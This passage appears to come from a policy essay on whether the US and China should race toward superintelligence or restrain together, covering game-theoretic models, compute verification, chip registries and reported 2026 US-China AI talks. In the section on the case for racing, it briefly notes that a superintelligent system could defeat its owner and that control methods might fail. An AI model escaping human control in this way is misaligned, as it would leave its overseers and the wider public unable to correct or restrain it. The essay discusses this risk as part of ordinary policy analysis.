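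The letter is fairly weak evidence that staff can act as a check. None of the signers refused to do anything, and they included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so signing was not much of a challenge to management. But the letter showed employees how many of their colleagues shared their fears. If Naunihal Singh is right that soldiers in a coup join the side they expect to win, knowing what colleagues think could greatly affect whether employees obey a leader's illegitimate order.

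Immigration policy affects how freely AI researchers can refuse work. An H-1B worker who resigns usually has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the United States. Permanent residence would remove that pressure, and would not weaken security if the government had already vetted the person. In China, an engineer whose family needs official permission to travel risks even more by refusing.

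Automation weakens this check no matter how secure the employees are. Suppose one in ten employees at a 1,000-person laboratory would help a leader seize power. If the work takes 700 people, those 100 helpers are too few. If AI has cut the number needed to 80, they are enough, even if the other 900 employees all refuse.

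## Is it better to race or to hold back together, and could an agreement be verified?

The United States can restrict chips and visas on its own, but it would struggle to hold off on building superintelligence for long unless China did too. Either government's interest in such an agreement depends on what it expects to gain from racing, and whether the agreement would hold depends on how well each could check on the other.

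### Why the case for racing undercuts itself

In "The Manhattan Trap", Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument what advocates of racing assume, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They then work out what else follows from these assumptions.

Losing control would be worse with a system able to defeat the armies of the great powers, because it could also defeat its owner's army. It would also be more likely, because the system would have to improve extremely fast to stay ahead of every rival's AI, and methods that had kept weaker systems under control might fail before anyone could replace them. If a system could become this powerful, rivals would also have a motive to attack the project, and its managers would have the means to seize power at home.

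If AI won't give the winner a decisive advantage, coming second is tolerable and most of the reason for racing disappears. Partial doubt doesn't strengthen the case for racing much either. A government that thinks there is a one in five chance of a decisive advantage should reduce its estimates of the benefit of winning, and of much of the danger, by about the same proportion.

The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that a threat to humanity is also a threat to every nation, so states that care about survival should want to remove it. Katzke and Futerman reply that a state may accept a smaller risk to everyone to avoid a larger risk to itself. In their example, the United States prefers a 10% risk from building superintelligence to a 20% risk from China building it. As calculated earlier, adding a 15% chance that the American controllers seize power makes building it the riskier choice.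 The two choices are equally risky when that chance is about 11%, or about 22% for someone who considers a domestic tyranny half as bad as the other outcomes.

But this sum is a poor guide to what a government will do, because the people deciding might be the ones who would hold the power. A president who trusts himself will leave out the 15% and go back to comparing 10% with 20%. Citizens and legislators therefore have good reason to oppose a race because of the danger of an American coup, but that danger gives us little reason to expect the executive to call one off.

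### A trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Each side prefers that both hold back, but would rather race than hold back alone. The table gives the value of each outcome to one side, using Katzke and Futerman's illustrative numbers.

| | The other side restrains | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **This side restrains** | 10 | 0 |
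| **This side races** | 2 | 1 |

(The paper's own table prints the column player's number first, the reverse of the usual order.)

If *p* is the chance that the other side restrains, restraint is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better when 10*p* is more than 1 + *p*, or when *p* is above 1/9 (about 11%). On these numbers, a government could believe that its rival would probably race and still do better by holding back.

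*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND paper by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, uses a less hopeful game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer that neither did.

The two games differ in the value of racing alone. If that value rose from 2 to more than 10, the table above would become a prisoner's dilemma, and trusting the other side would only make racing more tempting. But restraint becomes fragile well before that point:

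| Change to the numbers | How likely the rival's restraint must be for restraint to pay |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Racing alone is worth 9 | 50% |
| Holding back alone is worth −9 | 56% |
| Both of these changes | 91% |
| Racing alone is worth 12 | Restraint never pays |

In the fourth row, both sides still prefer joint restraint to any other outcome, but each would have to be almost certain that the other will hold back before doing so itself. Cooperation can therefore be unlikely even when the situation is a trust dilemma.

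The value of racing alone depends on the danger and on what a government wants. Suppose a government values sole control of a safe superintelligence at 1, joint restraint at 0.8 and a disaster at 0. If building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of disaster, racing alone is worth 0.9, which is more than joint restraint, and the government is in a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk is 30%, racing alone is worth 0.7, which is less than joint restraint, and the government is in a trust dilemma. A government that cared only about safety might value joint restraint at 0.95, and would then prefer it even at a 10% risk.

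Katzke and Futerman assume that governments race only to protect themselves. This assumption is fair for testing the argument of people who say they want to race in self-defence, but it may be wrong about actual governments. If just one of the two governments prefers winning alone to joint restraint, the other will expect it to race and will race too.

Trump's public statements fit the prisoner's dilemma better. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("super intelligence") reports that he called the technology "almost completely good" at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. A president who thinks the danger is small and the prize is large has little reason to hold back, even if he trusts his rival. Convincing evidence of danger could change this more than a better treaty would, because it would make winning alone less valuable.

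### How reliable would the checks have to be?

The purpose of verification depends on the game. In a trust dilemma, neither side wants to cheat as long as it believes the other is complying, so the checks only have to reassure each side. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the checks could be far from perfect. They add that trust could grow as each side saw the other keep the agreement.

In a prisoner's dilemma, checks have to make each side expect to do worse by cheating than by holding back. Suppose a side gets 12 if it races alone, 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it will start racing too, and the cheat will get 1 instead of 12. The chance of discovery then has to be above 18% to deter cheating. If racing alone is worth 50, the chance has to be above 82%. Checks therefore have to be more reliable when governments expect to gain more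 from winning.

No single method has to be enough to verify an agreement. Katzke and Futerman suggest combining satellites and other intelligence with whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips. If satellites had a 50% chance of finding a secret project, chip records 50% and whistleblowers 20%, and these chances were independent, the project would escape all three only 20% of the time. In practice they would not be independent, because a government hiding a project would try to defeat all three methods together.

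An agreement could also rely less on whistleblowers in China than in the United States. A Chinese engineer whose family needs official permission to travel would take an enormous risk by telling foreign inspectors about a secret data centre. An American engineer could face prosecution, but would have lawyers, newspapers and members of Congress to turn to. Beijing might therefore learn more from American whistleblowers than Washington would from Chinese ones, so American negotiators would have reason to insist on checks that don't depend on whistleblowers.

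### Chips, buildings and electricity

The largest data centres would be the easiest to check. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips draws roughly 140 megawatts, including its servers and cooling. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would need construction on a scale that satellites could easily see. Satellite monitoring also gives a rival no information it could not already get.

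Satellites can show that a data centre exists, and heat or power use can suggest that it is running, but neither can show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To check that, a treaty would need records of where the advanced chips are and some way to find out what they are doing.

New chips would be fairly simple to register because only a few factories make the best ones, but chips already in use would be harder. On the estimates used earlier, China has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, perhaps 370,000 of them smuggled. A full register would require Chinese companies to declare chips they obtained illegally under American law, which they would be unlikely to do without an amnesty. The undeclared chips would be enough for three clusters, each equivalent to 100,000 H100s.

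Counting errors matter even more for American chips. If inspectors missed 5% of the chips in each country, they would miss about 85,000 in China, a little less than one large cluster. In the United States, which has about 27 million, they would miss 1.35 million, nearly four fifths of China's entire stock. A Chinese negotiator would therefore have at least as much reason as an American one to worry about the accuracy of the count, although American debate about verification is mostly about Chinese cheating.

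Software that reports a chip's location, like the system Nvidia has built, would make counting chips easier if both governments trusted it. The Chinese government would have good reason to distrust software that an American company designed and could update. It might accept software that engineers from both countries had examined, or it might prefer sealed devices at a building's entrance that record chips going in and out.

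### What inspection gives away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman draw on, argue that arms control is so rare mainly because it requires monitoring. Inspectors have to see enough to know that a state is complying, or nobody will trust the agreement, but what they see may also help a rival attack that state. If inspections would reveal too much, a government may prefer an arms race.

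An AI data centre would hold secrets its owner wanted to protect. Inspectors who examined the training code might learn methods that took years to develop, and access to the weights would let them steal the model. Records of chip activity could reveal military customers, and a detailed plan of the building would help anyone who later wanted to sabotage it.

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, identify two features that make a technology easier to control. The first is that its military uses are easy to tell from its civilian ones, so inspectors don't need to look closely. The second is that it isn't built into the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors see few unrelated secrets when they do look. A missile silo has both features, since it is easy to recognize and the civilian economy doesn't depend on it.

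AI in general fails both tests, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty covering all of it would probably fail. They think a ban on superintelligence projects is more promising, because such a project would stand out from most civilian AI and no economy would yet depend on what it produced. Keeping the largest training clusters separate from the computers that run military AI would limit what inspectors could learn about military systems. Katzke and Futerman would leave drones, cyberweapons and systems that could design biological weapons to separate agreements.

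This is sensible, but the line is less clear than it suggests. Companies train their best commercial models in the same data centers, with the same chips and largely the same methods, that they would use to pursue superintelligence. An agreement that stopped the most dangerous training runs would also stop companies from developing the products they most want to sell. It would cost far more than banning a weapon with no civilian use, and companies on both sides would lobby for exemptions.

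Inspectors could avoid seeing some secrets by checking records of the chips' calculations instead of the models themselves. For example, devices on a random sample of chips could periodically save a small piece of the calculation. A trusted machine inside the data centre could repeat that piece, compare the result with the declared training run and report only whether they matched. This would protect the model's weights much better than letting foreign engineers read the code. But both sides would have to trust the machine, and it would check only chips that the owner had declared.

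### A limit that wears away

A limit on computing power restrains AI only as long as building a dangerous system takes more than the limit allows. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Katzke and Futerman accept that better algorithms, or methods for spreading one training run over many sites, would make control harder.

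Suppose training a dangerous system takes 100,000 H100s today. The table shows how many a training run of the same length would take later, at different rates of algorithmic progress.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | H100s needed after three years | H100s needed after six years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 30,000 | 8,800 |
| 2 times | 12,500 | 1,600 |
| 3 times | 3,700 | 140 |

If the computing power a project needs falls threefold each year, it falls 27-fold in three years. A project that once drew 140 megawatts would then draw about five, little enough to pass for an ordinary commercial data centre. In under four and a half years from the start, it could run on 750 H100s, the number a foreign data centre can provide to Chinese companies without triggering the American rule on rentals.

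The governments could lower the limit every year, but inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller data centres. After six years of threefold progress, they would be checking universities and medium-sized companies. A system that tracked every group of 140 chips in the world would itself give whoever ran it a great deal of power.

They could also restrict research into better algorithms, but that would be much harder to verify, because researchers can develop ideas anywhere with just a laptop. A limit on chips might slow this research anyway, since developers test new methods by running experiments. If the limit slowed progress from 3 times a year to 1.5 times, a dangerous project would need 30,000 H100s after three years rather than 3,700, and would be much easier to find.

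Such a limit can be expected to work for several years at most, which could still be very valuable. In Gan's example, a common rule sharply reduced the chance of catastrophe by making a dangerous period last 51 months longer. But if the computing power needed fell threefold each year, it would fall about a hundredfold over those extra months, so a fixed limit would have failed well before they ended.

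### What if one side cheats?

Detecting a violation helps only if the other side responds. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at the risk of a shooting conflict. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a treaty would need such threats, because they think political leaders who understood how dangerous a race was would stay in the agreement to avoid returning to one.

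That is plausible for two governments that both want restraint more than victory. It is less reassuring if a third country or a company wants something else, or if a new president thinks the danger is exaggerated. The small number of chip makers would help in those cases, because the two governments could cut off a cheat's chip supply without attacking anyone. If the cheat already had the chips it needed, the governments would have to choose between force, sabotage and resuming the race themselves.

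A side that kept its project ready to restart would suffer less if the other cheated. But keeping clusters of idle chips and trained staff would let either side break the agreement faster, so each would have to watch the other more closely. Dismantling the clusters would give more warning, but it would also leave a government that complied further behind if the other cheated.

### Treaties, agencies and joint projects

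Proposals for international control differ mainly in how much power they take from national governments. Rendall and colleagues list several calls for international restrictions on superintelligence or a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI. These include *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, and *A Global Convention to Govern the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 proposal by the philosopher William MacAskill. Other proposals would set up an international agency to regulate superintelligence, as three OpenAI leaders, including Sam Altman, suggested in 2023.

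Each country would keep its own companies and chips under restrictions of this kind. This would spread power more widely than a single world project would, but it would also make cheating easier. A laboratory allowed to train large models could secretly exceed the limit, and inspectors would have to look inside its data centres to find out.

The most ambitious proposals would give all advanced AI research to one international body. They borrow from the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed an international authority to own or manage all dangerous work on atomic energy. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first, and the plan failed. Any American offer on AI would raise the same question of who gives up what first, because the United States has most of the world's computing power.

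A monopoly would be easier to verify in one respect. If no other project were allowed to operate a large training cluster, finding one would prove a violation, whatever its purpose. But the monopoly would hold the kind of power that the treaty was meant to keep from any one government. If the US and China each had a veto over it, neither could easily use it against the other, but they could agree to use it against everyone else. Other countries would want votes, and their people would need some protection from the monopoly itself.

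Rendall and colleagues report that other writers want to steer AI towards forms that help defenders more than attackers. This would reduce the reward for winning without requiring anyone to stop. But nobody yet knows how far AI can be steered this way, and a system that finds weaknesses in software can help attackers as well as defenders.

Rendall and colleagues have more confidence in shared safety research, which they think might succeed even if other initiatives fail. No state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods for preventing that. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. Rendall and colleagues recommend bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as an early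 step.

This proposal has a large practical advantage because a country can start without a treaty or inspectors. If one laboratory discovers how to make advanced AI safer and publishes the method, even a rival that distrusts the laboratory can test and use it. Sharing could also show that a country doesn't want a race.

But safer technology can make racing more attractive. For the government in the earlier example, which valued joint restraint at 0.8, a 30% risk of disaster made restraint the better choice. If shared research cut the risk to 10%, it would prefer to race. The research would cut the danger by two thirds if the government was going to race anyway, but if it would otherwise have held back, the research would lead it to race at a 10% risk of disaster. Better control over AI would also help a ruler who wanted obedient machines. These are reasons to combine shared research with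 limits on development. They are weak reasons to keep safety methods secret, because there is no agreement on restraint for sharing to undermine.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China has proposed international rules for AI since October 2023, when Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. It called for AI to remain under human control, but also opposed technological monopolies and exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. These proposals are mostly about equal access and common standards, and don't include a limit on training that the United States could verify. Given these proposals, Beijing also seems unlikely to accept a treaty that left American chip controls in place.

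American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, the two sides held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, according to a 24 September statement by China's Commerce Ministry, reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) by Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. After Trump and Xi met in Washington that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House also said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

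China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. The difference in wording matters for Katzke and Futerman's plan, which depends on separating superintelligence from ordinary AI because only superintelligence might be practical to control. If the American text uses one name for both, negotiators will need other terms to define what an agreement covers.

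On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, described what he expected from the next meeting. The governments would exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

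Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened restrictions on renting chips. Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump wanted more cooperation on AI, energy and farm products, according to 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп*, a Bulgarian report.

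The most specific result came the following day, when Bessent said the presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the new agreement.

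Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump did not say what they would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. In a separate meeting, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue held its own session in November, because public accounts describe only what the leaders and Bessent said.

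TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military agreement. The two governments would have to decide what counts as a major action and how much a person must do. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour has 18 seconds for each, which would satisfy a rule requiring human involvement but leave little room for judgement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Outside observers could not tell whether a commander was doing that or exercising judgement.

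So the governments have begun with an area of AI that is especially hard to verify. Katzke and Futerman expect military AI to be hard to verify because it resembles civilian AI and armies will use it widely. Neither government has described an agreement that covers the largest training clusters, which satellites can see. Katzke and Futerman would call the Shenzhen understanding a weak commitment device, a public promise that a leader loses some credibility for breaking. The leader loses less credibility if nobody has written the promise down.

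The incident channel and the exchange of testing methods seem more useful for now. The channel could prevent the kind of mistake described earlier. Exchanging testing methods would be a modest version of the shared research that Rendall and colleagues recommend, and would help each government judge whether to believe the other's claims about a dangerous model.

Neither measure would slow AI development, and Bessent did not suggest that either should. He said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the military agreement, and that a technological lead was America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed any form of "globalist regulation". In Washington, the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, but that is not the government's position.

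Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. A small step towards a verifiable agreement would be for each government to declare the location and owner of every cluster above, say, 100,000 H100 equivalents. The other could check the list against satellite pictures without sending inspectors into the data centres. The declarations wouldn't limit either country's computing power, but leaving out a data centre would be an early sign that a government's promise of restraint could not be trusted, and accurate lists would give both governments a basis for further agreements.
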